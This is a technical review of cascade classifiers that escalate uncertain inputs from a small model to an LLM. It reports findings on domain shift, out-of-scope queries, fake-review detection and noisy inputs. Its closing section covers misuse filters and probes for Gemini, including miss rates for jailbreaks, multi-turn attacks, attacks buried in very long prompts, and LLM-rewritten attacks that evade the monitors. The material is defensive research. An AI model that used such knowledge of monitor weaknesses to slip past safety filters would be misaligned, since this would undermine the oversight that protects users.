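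*PRvL* (2025), a study of removing personal data from documents, found a similar gap between languages. On Italian text, which its BERT-based tagger had not been trained on, only 30% of what the tagger removed was personal data, compared with 87% to almost 100% for three LLMs. The tagger also found somewhat less of the personal data (91.5%) than the LLMs did (92.1% to 98.9%), but its main problem was false alarms.

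#### Evidence against

The pattern is weaker for hate speech. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four encoders and eight language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on one dataset and tested them on others. After training on a large, varied dataset, the encoders had an average AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78 on four other datasets, and the fine-tuned language models averaged 0.85 to 0.91. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

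Without fine-tuning, the same language models were much less reliable. On HateXplain, a set of social media posts, all eight scored 0.66 or less when Girón and colleagues simply asked whether a post was hate speech. The four encoders scored 0.68 to 0.73, even though they were trained on a different dataset. On HateCheck, a set of test cases built to probe difficulties such as negation, every prompted model except the smallest beat all four encoders. A hybrid that passed its uncertain cases to a prompted model could therefore have gained on HateCheck, but probably not much on HateXplain.

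Girón and colleagues replaced the single question with ten narrower ones, such as whether the post dehumanises its target, and trained a small decision tree to combine the answers. With training data only from other datasets, this raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score on HateXplain from 0.61 to 0.80.

A fine-tuned LLM can still do poorly on new data if its training data were narrow. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026), models trained on SciFact, a set of scientific claims to check against evidence, fell from a macro F1 of 86–88% to 36–44% on another set, HealthVer. SciFact claims labeled "not enough information" come with no evidence attached, so a model can learn to identify them by the missing evidence instead of by reading. This shortcut fails on HealthVer, which attaches relevant evidence to those claims too. By contrast, Mistral-7B trained on 1,008 HealthVer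 examples still reached 69.3% on SciFact.

Broader training helps for the same reason. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on a collection of hate-speech datasets, leaving one out each time. The fine-tuned model generally did better on the left-out dataset than the same model with only a prompt.

A change of users can also hurt a fine-tuned LLM. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, grouped people who had chatted with OpenAI models by how early they started and how often they wrote. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one group's prompts, then compared them on another group's prompts with copies fine-tuned on that second group. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models trained on the wrong group lost 88% of the comparisons. A small but consistent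 difference in quality would give the same result, so the figure doesn't show how much worse their answers were. The task was also open-ended chat, which is quite different from choosing a label.

Together, the results favour passing uncertain cases to an LLM that has been carefully prompted or tuned on varied data. A narrowly tuned LLM may fail on the same inputs as the small model.

### Does the gate notice the change?

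The large model can't correct the small model's confident errors, because the hybrid passes on only uncertain cases. These errors limit how much escalation can help, and they tend to be more common on unfamiliar topics.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied this before LLM hybrids existed. Their system declined to answer when its confidence was low, the same decision a gate makes. They trained BERT to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mix of Wikipedia questions and questions from another source, such as news or trivia. The table shows how many questions the system could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80% or 90%.

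| Confidence score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top-class probability, with BERT also trained on a second domain | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained on familiar questions | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on familiar questions and a second domain | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

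BERT was more overconfident on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. A wrong answer about a news story could therefore receive a higher confidence score than a right answer about a Wikipedia passage, and a single threshold kept too many wrong answers about news stories. The error predictor was a lightweight classifier with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. Training it on examples from a second domain helped even though the test questions came from a third. The same examples were less useful for training BERT itself.

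Predictors that rely on a model's internals can transfer badly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained detectors to identify false answers from neuron activity in five LLMs. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in others, and it fell by at least 0.16 for every model. Nguyen's scorer, trained on question embeddings, had a similar weakness on trivia.

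#### GQR-Bench

Out-of-scope inputs are the hardest case because the small model has no correct label to choose. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) introduces GQR-Bench, a benchmark for these inputs. Systems must sort questions into law, finance and health, and reject everything else. The out-of-scope inputs come from seven datasets that include hate speech, posts in Danish and Slovak, and ordinary questions about other subjects. None of the systems was trained on these datasets. The classifiers in the table reject a query when no class reaches the threshold in brackets, except the support vector machine (SVM), which uses one yes/no classifier for each domain.

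| Model | Familiar queries sorted correctly | Out-of-scope queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (0.99) | 99.9% | 19.8% |
| ModernBERT (0.99) | 99.9% | 19.7% |
| SVM on text embeddings | 99.4% | 71.2% |
| WideMLP (0.75) | 93.7% | 73.3% |
| WideMLP (0.99) | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 88.0% |

The two fine-tuned encoders classified the familiar queries almost perfectly, but they also gave scores of at least 0.99 to about four out of five queries that belonged to no class. WideMLP, a much simpler network that looks only at which words a text contains, rejected far more of these, probably because it has little evidence for any class when the words are unfamiliar. However, it also rejected or misclassified more of the queries that did belong to a class.

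Šléher and colleagues tested these models separately, not as hybrids, but their results allow an estimate of how a hybrid would perform. Suppose a gate escalated every query on which BERT's confidence was below 0.99, and Llama 3.1 rejected 88% of the out-of-scope queries it received. The gate would escalate 19.8% of all out-of-scope queries, and the hybrid would reject about 17% (0.198 × 0.88), compared with 88% for Llama alone. With WideMLP as the small model, the hybrid would reject about 80%.

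GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 rejected only about 45% of a set of machine-learning questions, while WideMLP rejected 94%. Both LLMs date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Messages that fit no known intent

UDRIL, a dialogue system by Zaera and colleagues, is a complete hybrid for this problem. An algorithm learns a set of reference points from DistilBERT's embeddings of the training messages, then approximates the embedding of each new message from those points. The gate uses the reconstruction error, a distance, as its uncertainty score. A message unlike anything in the training data has a large error, so UDRIL sends it to Llama 3.1-8B with DistilBERT's shortlist.

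Zaera and colleagues tested three thresholds, which they call low, moderate and high routing, and also tried escalating every message. They used three public sets of chatbot messages (from a mattress shop, a seller of fitness supplements and a gaming company) and 6,492 messages from their own company's users. They tested Llama both without fine-tuning and after fine-tuning it on five messages per intent. The table shows F1 scores.

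| Routing | Public sets, untuned LLM | Public sets, tuned LLM | Company data, untuned LLM | Company data, tuned LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.607 | 0.722 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Moderate | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| High | 0.628 | 0.761 | 0.790 | 0.853 |
| All messages | 0.623 | 0.757 | 0.748 | 0.850 |

On the public sets, F1 rose as the hybrid escalated more messages to the LLM, up to the high setting. Escalating the remaining messages did not help, so the gate had kept the right ones with DistilBERT. DistilBERT still supplied the shortlist in the bottom row, so that row does not show the LLM working alone.

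On the company's data, the system got worse each time more messages were passed to the untuned Llama. DistilBERT had plenty of training examples there, and it had already labeled a growing share of the additional messages correctly. Llama introduced more errors in these messages than it corrected. Fine-tuning removed this problem, and F1 stayed near 0.85 at every escalation setting.

These figures do not include DistilBERT on its own, so they don't directly show how much the hybrid improves on it. The improvement must be large on the gaming company's messages, because most of them are out of scope and DistilBERT has no label for that.

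#### Catching strangers and serving customers

After fine-tuning, Llama chose the "out of scope" option more often. On the company's data, with every message escalated, the share of out-of-scope messages it caught (out-of-scope recall) rose from 0.403 to 0.698, and accuracy on in-scope messages rose from 0.768 to 0.856. But on the public sets, in-scope accuracy fell from 0.806 to 0.743 for the mattress shop and from 0.599 to 0.547 for the gaming company. Some customers with ordinary requests would have been told the chatbot couldn't help.

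How much this matters depends on the traffic. Zaera and colleagues compared their system, at high routing, with a method from *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* that runs Mistral 7B twice on a message. On the gaming company's messages, the older method had an out-of-scope recall of 0.950 and an in-scope accuracy of 0.411. UDRIL had 0.748 and 0.557. If *s* is the share of messages that are out of scope, the share that each system handles correctly is:

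```
two-step Mistral = 0.950 s + 0.411 (1 − s)
UDRIL            = 0.748 s + 0.557 (1 − s)
```

UDRIL and the older method handle the same share of messages correctly when 42% of messages are out of scope. At the test set's 68%, the older method handles about 78% of messages correctly and UDRIL about 69%. If only 20% were out of scope, UDRIL would lead by 60% to 52%. An engineer therefore needs to estimate the out-of-scope share before choosing between them.

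The distance score caught far more out-of-scope messages than BERT's confidence did in GQR-Bench. Depending on the threshold, UDRIL's gate escalated 70–96% of them for the supplement seller, 84–98% for the mattress shop and 79–98% for the gaming company. The score may not explain the whole difference, because Zaera and colleagues saw only some degradation when they used entropy instead. Their classifier had to separate 21 to 57 intents, some with few examples, while the encoders in GQR-Bench only had to separate three very different domains. An easy task probably makes a classifier's probabilities more extreme.

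The gate was worse at finding ordinary mistakes. At the most conservative setting, it escalated only 40% of the supplement seller's in-scope messages that DistilBERT had mislabeled. This helps explain why sending few messages to the large model gave the worst results on the public sets.

Escalating most out-of-scope messages is also expensive when they make up most of the traffic. For the gaming company, escalating 98% of them means sending at least two-thirds of all traffic to the LLM.

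Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the supplement seller's intents and used it for the other two companies, with results comparable to tuning it on each company's own intents. The LLM stage seems to learn how to choose from a described list, a skill it can reuse when the list changes. DistilBERT still needed training on each company's messages.

### Fake reviews in a new domain

*A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of escalation with retraining. Its small model, a RoBERTa fine-tuned on hotel and restaurant reviews, estimates the probability that a review is fake. If the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, the review goes to Llama 3.1-8B.

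The LLM also receives RoBERTa's probability, along with evidence from a collection of about 769,000 labeled Yelp reviews. The system finds the 20 reviews most similar to the new one and gives the LLM the share that are fake, how close the nearest one is, and the text of the closest three.

The new domain was a sample of 3,000 reviews of other kinds of product. Language models had written about half of them as fakes, so the kind of deception changed along with the topic. For the retrained version, Kostin and colleagues trained RoBERTa for five more passes (epochs) over 60% of the new reviews and tested it on the other 40%.

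| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 0.579 | 0.561 | 0.682 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa and LLM | 0.630 | 0.639 | 0.579 | 0.608 |
| Retrained RoBERTa alone | 0.830 | 0.765 | 0.928 | 0.839 |
| Retrained RoBERTa and LLM | 0.843 | 0.807 | 0.883 | 0.843 |

Without retraining, the LLM raised precision (the share of flagged reviews that were fake) by 8 points and lowered recall (the share of fakes that the system flagged) by 10. The small fall in F1 was not significant.

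The gate sent 1,463 of the 3,000 reviews to the LLM, which corrected 153 more errors than it introduced. The reported precision and recall imply about 306 fewer false alarms and 153 more missed fakes. So the LLM mostly changed "fake" to "genuine", and about two-thirds of those changes were correct.

Raising RoBERTa's cut-off for flagging a review as fake from a probability of 0.5 to 0.7 might have had a similar effect. It would also have cleared the doubtful reviews, with no LLM call, but Kostin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. The missing test matters because, on a set of hotel reviews with only 10% fakes, the LLM raised accuracy from 0.671 to 0.766, whereas calling every review genuine would have scored 0.90.

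The retrieved evidence did not help in the new domain. When Kostin and colleagues left it out of the prompt, accuracy was almost the same (0.627) and F1 was higher (0.635). The collection contains restaurant and hotel reviews, 86% of them genuine, so the nearest neighbours of a book review are little help in judging whether a language model wrote it. In one of the paper's examples, the LLM correctly classified a book review as genuine, partly because none of its 20 neighbours were fake. The same evidence could have led it to classify a fake review as genuine.

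#### The reviews that never reached the LLM

RoBERTa labeled the other 1,537 reviews itself, 51% of the total, so the LLM could not change those labels. To match the retrained model's accuracy of 0.830, the LLM would have needed to correct 753 more errors than it introduced. Even a perfect LLM could have done that only if RoBERTa was wrong on more than half of the 1,463 reviews it escalated.

Kostin and colleagues used one LLM from 2024 and ran each experiment once. A current LLM might get more cases right, but the task may limit the gain. In the study that produced these reviews, people correctly told fake reviews from genuine ones only 55% of the time, while classifiers trained on the same kind of review reached 97% accuracy. The useful clues seem to be statistical traces that a model learns from labeled examples. General knowledge is more useful for tasks such as deciding whether a job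 application belongs in a mattress shop's inbox.

### Escalation compared with retraining

RoBERTa's accuracy fell 23 points, from 0.813 on familiar reviews to 0.579 in the new domain. Escalation recovered 5 of those points, and retraining recovered all of them. The 23-point loss is approximate because the familiar test set had fewer fake reviews, but this does not affect the comparison between escalation and retraining. After retraining, escalation added only 1.3 points, and the gate sent 21% of reviews to the LLM instead of 49%.

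A larger test on 8,087 reviews from the new domain supports the same conclusion. The hybrid had an F1 of 0.54 without retraining and 0.90 after RoBERTa was trained on 2,264 reviews from that domain. Two classifiers trained on about 32,000 reviews from the domain reached 0.95 and 0.97 without an LLM.

Kamath and colleagues, by contrast, got more from new examples by training an error predictor than by training BERT. The results differ because Kostin and colleagues had labeled examples of exactly the reviews they wanted to classify, while Kamath and colleagues assumed that nobody knew what questions would arrive and so used examples from a different domain than the test questions.

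Retraining can worsen a model's performance on its original data, and they did not report how the retrained RoBERTa does on the original hotel and restaurant reviews. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, measured this loss for a multilingual BERT trained to detect offensive English posts. They continued its training on up to 500 examples from a second dataset, in English, French or Arabic. The model learned the new data efficiently, but its performance on the original task fell 4 to 9 times as much as when it was trained on both datasets together. Joint training lowered performance on the original task by 3.2 to 4.1 points and raised it on the new data by 8.1 to 42.6 points.

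A shop that still receives its old kinds of message should therefore mix the old training examples with the new ones. Escalation leaves the small model unchanged, so it can't cause this damage, and it can start before anyone labels new messages. It also suits out-of-scope messages better than retraining does, because they are too varied for any training set to cover. For a new product line or group of customers, however, the results on fake reviews suggest using escalation to limit the losses while someone labels a few thousand training examples.

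## What do noise and damaged inputs do to the hand-off?

Noise makes the small model wrong more often, and it can distort the uncertainty score that should flag those errors. The LLM usually receives the same damaged input, so its answer may get worse too.

A distorted confidence score can be too high or too low. Suppose the mattress shop starts taking spoken messages, and the speech recogniser turns "the zip on my cover broke" into "the ship on my cover broke". Because of the word "ship", the small model might answer *order status* with a confidence of 0.95. The gate then keeps the wrong label, an error called overconfident keeping, which doesn't show up in the LLM bill. Or the small model might correctly choose *warranty claim*, but with a confidence of only 0.55. The shop then pays for an LLM call that can't improve the answer, which is called needless escalation.

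Most direct tests of these failures use photographs, and their second stage is usually a larger image network or a person instead of an LLM.

### A gate that fails on damaged photographs

In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (August 2026) tested the hand-off on two collections of tiny photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100. A simple image network, fine-tuned with the Gatekeeper loss, passed its uncertain cases to ResNet-18, a larger standard network. They trained both networks on clean pictures, fixed the confidence threshold at 0.7, and then tested the cascade on 19 types of damage, including grain, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five severities.

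They judged the gate by its deferral score, the 0-to-1 measure that Rabanser and colleagues used for Gatekeeper. The formula uses the accuracy of the gate, of random escalation and of an ideal gate at every escalation rate *r*:

```
deferral score = ∫ (gate − random) dr  /  ∫ (ideal − random) dr
```

On clean pictures, the cascade came close to the large network:

| Clean pictures | Small network | Large network | Cascade | Deferral score | Escalated |
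|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.752 | 0.941 | 0.922 | 0.686 | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.357 | 0.771 | 0.744 | 0.667 | 78.7% |

#### The gate breaks while the large network still works

On CIFAR-10 with the mildest grain, the large network classified 84% of pictures correctly and the small one 67%, so escalation could still have raised accuracy considerably. But grain cut the deferral score from 0.686 to about 0.35. Mitra and colleagues estimate that the cascade lost about 19 points of accuracy that a working gate could have recovered.

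The size of that loss is doubtful because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives the gap between 0.84 and 0.67 as 27 points, but it is 17. It also puts the cascade's accuracy under the mildest grain at about 0.58, which is lower than the small network alone. Random escalation would have had an accuracy between 0.67 and 0.84. The 0.58 figure is therefore hard to reconcile with a deferral score above zero, which means the gate did better than random on average.

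The fall in the deferral score is more convincing, but it may have two causes. The small network's confidence may have become a worse guide to its errors. The large network also made more errors than on clean pictures, perhaps on the same pictures that were hardest for the small network. Grain was also the worst case, and the cascade's accuracy stayed between about 0.75 and 0.90 with snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.

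#### Both networks collapse

On CIFAR-100, the cascade's accuracy fell from 0.744 to about 0.46 under the mildest noise and 0.10 under the heaviest. Under the heaviest noise, both networks were right on fewer than 10% of images, so no gate could have helped. Mitra and colleagues suggest that the number of classes determines which failure occurs. This is plausible because noise can hide the finer details needed to tell 100 classes apart, but they compared only two datasets.

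#### Escalation falls as the pictures get worse

Mitra and colleagues also tested 30-frame sequences in which a picture gradually degrades. Accuracy fell from 0.922 to between 0.80 and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.744 to between 0.51 and 0.59 on CIFAR-100. The escalation rate also fell, from 50.5% to between 34% and 39% on CIFAR-10, and from 78.7% to between 59% and 62% on CIFAR-100. A good gate would have escalated more as accuracy dropped.

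This is overconfident keeping, and it is hard to notice in use. An engineer watching the system would see fewer calls to the large model and a smaller bill. The cascade's labels also changed less often from frame to frame than in the clean baseline, which could look like stability. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the label for a clean picture repeated 30 times would never change.

The paper's reported energy savings should also be treated with caution. Mitra and colleagues report that the CIFAR-100 cascade produced a tenth of the large network's emissions. But the cascade sent 78.7% of clean pictures to that network, so it should have used at least 78.7% as much energy. Their figure for the cascade is even lower than their figure for the small network alone, which the cascade has to run on every picture.

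### Systems that become more cautious

Other image systems escalated more when the inputs got worse. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) offers the most useful comparison because it changes only the size of the model. Ferdous showed 100 photographs of food to two versions of Qwen2-VL, a language model that can also read images, and asked them to choose the name of each dish from four options. The versions had 2 and 7 billion parameters, and both stored their weights in 4 bits to save memory. Ferdous set a threshold on each model's token probabilities so that the model kept 90% of its answers on clean photographs, then used the same threshold on degraded ones.

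| Model | Photographs | Answers kept | Accuracy of kept answers | Confident errors, share of all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | clean | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| 2B | very dark | 48% | 88% | 6% |
| 2B | strong glare | 65% | 82% | 12% |
| 7B | clean | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| 7B | very dark | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| 7B | strong glare | 44% | 100% | 0% |

The larger model was too cautious on the 100 very dark photographs. It was right on 80 but kept only 39 answers, all of them correct, and would have escalated 41 other correct answers along with its 20 wrong ones. On the same photographs, the smaller model kept 6 wrong answers and would have escalated 17 right ones.

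The difference is in the quality of the score. The AUROC of the token probabilities averaged 0.98 across all conditions for the larger model and 0.80 for the smaller one. Compression explains much of that gap. At 16-bit precision, the smaller model had an AUROC of 0.95, but its accuracy was only 1.6 points higher than in the 4-bit version. Engineers often compress a small model to make it cheaper, and a test of accuracy alone would miss most of the damage to the gate. However, each condition had only 100 photographs, so the 12% of confident errors under glare are 12 answers, and Ferdous did not connect a second model to take the uncertain cases.

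#### Damaged crops

In *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*, Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026) tested a complete cascade that sorts photographs Kenyan maize farmers take for insurance claims. A light model estimates the probability that the crop is damaged. Images scoring above 0.5 go to a second model, which classifies them as drought or weeds.

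When Hagbe and colleagues added sensor noise to the light model's images, the escalation rate rose from 85.6% to 96.8%. The light model flagged 99.7% of the damaged crops, up from 96.9%. They call this a safe failure, because the noise led to more checks instead of more missed damage.

Noise made the system escalate more cases, which is safe only for farmers with a real loss. The share of healthy crops that the light model recognised fell from 45.5% to 11.0%. The second model has no "healthy" label, so it calls every healthy crop it receives either drought or weeds. The gate responds to the probability of damage, not to uncertainty. Escalation rose because noise pushed the light model towards "damaged", the answer its training already favoured. If noise had pushed it towards "healthy", the same gate would have missed more damaged crops.

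Hagbe and colleagues gave the second model clean images in that test because they assumed it would run on a server with controlled image processing, but a server can't restore detail that a farmer's phone never recorded. When they added the noise to both models' images, the cascade lost its advantage in robustness. The second model's F1 fell from 0.932 to 0.745 on damaged crops and from 0.893 to 0.569 on drought.

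#### Blood vessels in the eye

Maganti (2026) reports in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* that uncertainty estimates can degrade less than accuracy when images are noisy or blurred. The system labels each pixel in a photograph of the retina as blood vessel or background, and passes the most uncertain pixels to a person. Maganti tested noise and blur at two strengths. Dice measures how well the predicted vessels overlap with those an expert marked, with 1 for a perfect match.

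| Damage | Dice | AUROC of the uncertainty score | Cut in error rate from deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Under strong damage, Dice fell by 76% and AUROC by 14%. The AUROC figure understates the loss, because a useless score still has an AUROC of 0.5. Counting only the part above 0.5, the uncertainty score lost 42% of its value under strong damage and 44% under mild damage, where Dice lost 32%. The uncertainty score therefore declined more slowly than Dice only under strong damage, and even mild damage made deferral nearly useless.

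Natural changes did much less harm. On retina photographs from two other collections, with different cameras and patients, Dice fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, but AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 on one collection and 0.835 on the other. Maganti suggests that the new errors fell where the model was already unsure, such as at the edges of vessels.

#### Why the results differ

The rule for escalation explains part of the disagreement. Maganti's rule defers a fixed share of the pixels in each image, so damage can't reduce the number checked. With a fixed confidence threshold, as in the cascade by Mitra and colleagues, anything that raises confidence also cuts escalation. The results also depend on the quality of the score, as the two sizes of Qwen2-VL show, and on which answer a model tends to give when the evidence is poor. For the crops, that happened to be the cautious answer.

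The type of picture alone does not seem to determine whether damage raises a model's uncertainty. *SAFE-KD* (Khazem, 2026) also used damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, with a single network that can stop at an early layer when it is confident. It reports that uncertainty rose on damaged pictures and sent them on to the deeper layers, the opposite of what Mitra and colleagues found with gradual damage. The supporting figures are error rates of 30.2 at the first exit and 20.9 at the last, which show that the deeper layers were better but not how many damaged pictures reached them.

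When the classifier's confidence score is unreliable, a system can check the input itself. *Edges Before Embeddings* (2026) describes a small network that sorts photographs into sharp, blurred and uncertain before a large vision-language model sees them. The network takes about 7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and had an F1 of 0.975 at detecting blur on a standard test set. This kind of check doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, so overconfidence doesn't affect it, but it also doesn't show whether the classifier would have handled the blurred image correctly.

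### Typos and scanning errors

No published study appears to have tested a complete text hybrid, with an LLM behind the gate, on typos, speech-recognition errors or scanned text. The image results imply that a threshold set on clean inputs can fail in either direction, but they aren't a good guide to the size of the losses on text. Grain changes every pixel of a picture, while a typo changes one word and often leaves the rest of the message intact. LLMs have also learned from a lot of misspelled writing, so the second stage may handle damaged inputs better than ResNet-18 did.

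In December 2026, Brom and Li tested the small-model stage of such a hybrid in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. They used two decision models of the type that Li and Chen combined in a cascade. Jev is a commercial model, and Laya is an open one that Brom and Li fine-tuned to identify the intent of requests to a voice assistant. Using clean requests, they chose thresholds intended to make at least 95% of the kept answers right. They then added typos to 10% of the words, swapped some neighbouring words, and removed accents and punctuation.

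They repeated this 1,000 times, choosing the threshold from a different sample each time. The last two columns show how often accuracy on the kept answers fell below 95%.

| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Target missed, clean | Target missed, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
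| Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

The 100% is probably less serious than it looks. Laya was right on 97.3% of clean requests, so its threshold could keep almost every answer and still meet the 95% target. If it did, about 94% of the kept answers were right after the noise was added, only one point below the target. Jev had no such margin in Portuguese and needed a stricter gate from the start, which would explain why it held up best. An accurate small model can therefore have the weakest gate, because its threshold can meet the target on clean inputs without rejecting many answers.

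Brom and Li also searched for the single typo that would do the most harm to each request. One typo changed Laya's answer on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests, and three changed it on 77.5%. The median confidence in the original answers that changed was 0.9999, so high confidence in a clean message does not mean that a typo won't change the answer. But a gate is applied only to the damaged message, and in the three examples that Brom and Li print, confidence after the typos was 0.92, 0.90 and 0.33. A threshold of 0.95 would have escalated all three, while a threshold of 0.7 would have kept two wrong answers.

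Token probabilities also become less useful on misspelled text. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) used school mathematics problems to test language models that write by filling in blanks over several passes. The AUROC of the confidence score was 0.666 on clean problems, 0.633 when common human misspellings replaced some words, and 0.575 when the letters were artificially scrambled. The artificial noise did more harm partly because it also scrambled the numbers, making many problems unsolvable, so tests with artificial noise may overstate the effect of ordinary typos.

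Training on noisy examples helps the small model. Brom and Li added noise to half of Laya's training requests, which raised its accuracy on noisy text by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 in English without lowering it on clean text. In Portuguese, this recovered about half the accuracy lost to noise. Another option is to correct the text first. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) puts a correction step before a simple classifier of biomedical text and tests it on simulated scanning errors. It also tests the correction step on clean text, which is sensible because correction can introduce errors.

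### Speech

Moderate transcription errors may do little harm to accuracy. Udayagiri and colleagues did not test their emotion-recognition hybrid on noisy transcripts, but they cite a 2024 study by Li, Bell and Lai that used two of the same datasets. On IEMOCAP, a classifier was right on 74.3% of utterances with perfect transcripts and 74.7% when the speech recogniser got about 12% of the words wrong. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when the recogniser got nearly 40% of the words wrong. These figures don't measure how transcription errors affect the confidence scores that a gate would use.

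Speech not meant for a device can make up most of what its confidence gate flags as uncertain. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) studied a deployed smartwatch voice assistant that gives health support, mostly to people aged 60 to 90. The watch gives a generic reply when its confidence in the intent of a request is below a threshold, which happens with 6–7% of requests. Of 3,030 different utterances that had triggered this reply, 70.6% were not addressed to the watch, whose microphone had picked up, for example, a television or a conversation with someone else. Only 24.1% were clear requests for something the watch could do.

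In a hybrid, all of these would go to the LLM. It could handle the clear requests but should ignore most of the others, so its prompt needs an option for speech that isn't a request. Schneider and colleagues found that a trained classifier outperformed small LLMs even at this second stage. It separated real requests from background speech with 90.8% accuracy, against 89.1% for the best LLM, Gemma 4 with 4 billion parameters. On the real requests, the best classifier chose the right function or fallback label 84.0% of the time, and the best LLM 75.9%. Giving the LLMs a shortlist of five intents from another classifier lowered their accuracy to 71.7% or less, perhaps because garbled words kept the right intent off the list.

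The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because they were trained on other utterances from the same collection while the LLMs had only a prompt. Schneider and colleagues also chose small LLMs to keep delays short, and a leading model might do better.

Even a leading model can't recover a word that the transcript has lost. In the examples in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), recognition errors changed key words, and the LLM that read the transcript misunderstood the request. A model that listened to the recording often got the meaning right, but it could get details wrong. In one example, it heard a request for rap as one for rock, while the transcript had the right word. A voice system that keeps the recording could therefore give the LLM both the audio and the transcript.

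## How does the design perform in filters that detect misuse?

In misuse filters, a hybrid can come close to an LLM's accuracy, and may exceed it, at a few percent of the cost. The small model's confident errors remain the main weakness, because some users deliberately word their requests to get past that model.

A company that offers a model to the public may screen for dangerous requests, such as those for help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. An LLM that does the screening reads everything the main model reads, which can double the computing bill. A probe instead reuses the activations that the main model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter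 model.

Harmful requests are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms affects many users. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the system refuses everything the probe flags, it refuses about 10,000 harmless requests. If it instead sends the flagged requests to an LLM that clears 99% of the false alarms, it refuses about 100 harmless requests, and the LLM reads only about 1% of the traffic.

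### Google DeepMind's filter for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) trained the probes for its cyberattack filter on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, and then tested them on data that differed from the training set. The test sets included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, conversations that turned malicious only after several turns, and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards.

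They chose each probe's threshold on separate validation data, by minimising a weighted average of its error rates:

```
weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weight

weight 50   false alarms on ordinary requests
weight  5   missed attacks
weight  2   false alarms on harmless security questions
```

A user might ask a harmless security question, such as how a well-known data breach happened. With these weights, one extra point of false alarms on ordinary requests counts as much as ten extra points of misses on a set of attacks.

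The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an LLM from 2025. All figures are percentages.

| Error | Probe averaging all tokens | Attention probe | Redesigned probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary very long requests flagged | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
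| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten by an LLM missed | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Published weighted error | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The simplest probe averages its scores for all the tokens. A harmful request of 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 is one part in 18,000 of that average, so it barely changes the result. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still spreads the weight over the whole prompt. The redesigned probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute it.

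Taking a maximum can cause more false alarms on long prompts, because each position is another chance for one. One variant, which kept the highest single-token score from each of its 20 parts, caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but the training cost was 22 times as high.

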